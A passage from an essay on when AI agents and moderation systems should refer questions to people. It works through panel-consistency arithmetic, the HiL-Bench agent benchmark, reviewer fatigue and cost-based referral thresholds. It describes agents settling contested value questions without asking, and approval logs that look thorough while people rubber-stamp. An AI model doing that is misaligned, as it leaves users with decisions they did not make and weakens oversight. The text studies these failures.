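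The best method chose comments where the first decision went against the predicted majority. Choosing the comments with the most predicted disagreement brought more disagreements to light than choosing at random, but didn't seem to make decisions more consistent. A short calculation shows why. If three of the five raters sit on the panel, chosen at random, the chance of matching the majority of all five changes as follows:

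| Split among five raters | One rater decides | Panel of three decides |
|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | 80% | 100% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 70% |

A panel adds 20 points of consistency on a comment that splits moderators 4–1, but only 10 on one that splits them 3–2. An engineer with a consistency target and a limited number of panels would therefore use them on the less divisive comments. The main benefit of a panel on a 3–2 comment is that the moderators find out they disagree and can discuss the rule, which a consistency score doesn't measure.

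The simulation is only a substitute because raters can disagree out of carelessness as well as over values. It also assumes that every opinion takes the same time to give, so it can't show whether a limit on reviewers' time would crowd out cases that take longer to review.

### Too many questions

People who want to be consulted about hard questions may still dislike interruptions. Most of the eight moderators Koshy and colleagues interviewed wanted consistent decisions, but five raised concerns about workload. One pointed out that if an answer takes three days, "the post is gone". If a developer adjusts an agent using users' ratings, those ratings will reflect every interruption but not the questions the agent should have asked and didn't, because users won't know about them.

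*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask for help when they need it, and uses an F1 score to penalise both silence and too many questions. It found no model that consistently did well at avoiding both.

The score is reasonable for finding missing information, but it may penalise unasked questions too lightly when they concern values. Suppose a task has three points on which the agent should ask. An agent that asks 50 questions and covers all three scores about 0.11, while one that asks a single good question and guesses the other two answers scores 0.5. If one of those guesses settles something the user cared about, the user might have preferred the 50 questions.

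The reply is that a person who gets 50 questions will start approving them without reading. Some decline in attention is likely, since even the radiologists mentioned earlier became less accurate over 100 readings. These invented figures show how it could cancel out the benefit of asking more:

| Questions a day | Contested questions among them | Share the person reads carefully | Contested questions read carefully |
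|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| 20 | 6 | 60% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 9 | 15% | 1.4 |

The last row would look best in the agent's log, which would show nine contested questions and a person's approval for each. To check whether anyone reads the proposals, the deployer could occasionally include one that breaks a clear rule, cancel it if the person approves it, and count the approvals.

A confident system can also discourage people from thinking about a question that does reach them. One of the six moderators who later tried Venire said they would probably go with the model's prediction when they were unsure and the model seemed certain.

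An agent that asked once about each kind of case, instead of every time one came up, would ask fewer questions and still leave contested cases to people. The assistant that answers messages from the woman with dementia could ask the daughter once what to say about her mother's husband, and use that answer until her mother's condition changes. If it asks every time, the daughter will probably start tapping "yes" at work without thinking much about it.

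Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, describe something similar for content moderation. Besides yes or no, their model can answer that either the evidence or the policy's definition is inconclusive. Cases with too little evidence go to senior reviewers, while gaps in the policy lead people to change the guidelines or train the model further. A contested question can therefore reach the people who write the rules, and their answer can cover later cases.

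Their overall trigger still depends on the expected cost of mistakes, which they estimate from the customers a company would lose. They put the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of a mistake. By this rule, the system should refer a case only when its answer has less than a 36 percent chance of being right, though in their tests the best cut-off on the system's own score was near 50 percent. Their cost estimate would give almost no weight to a mistake that offends a few people who aren't customers.
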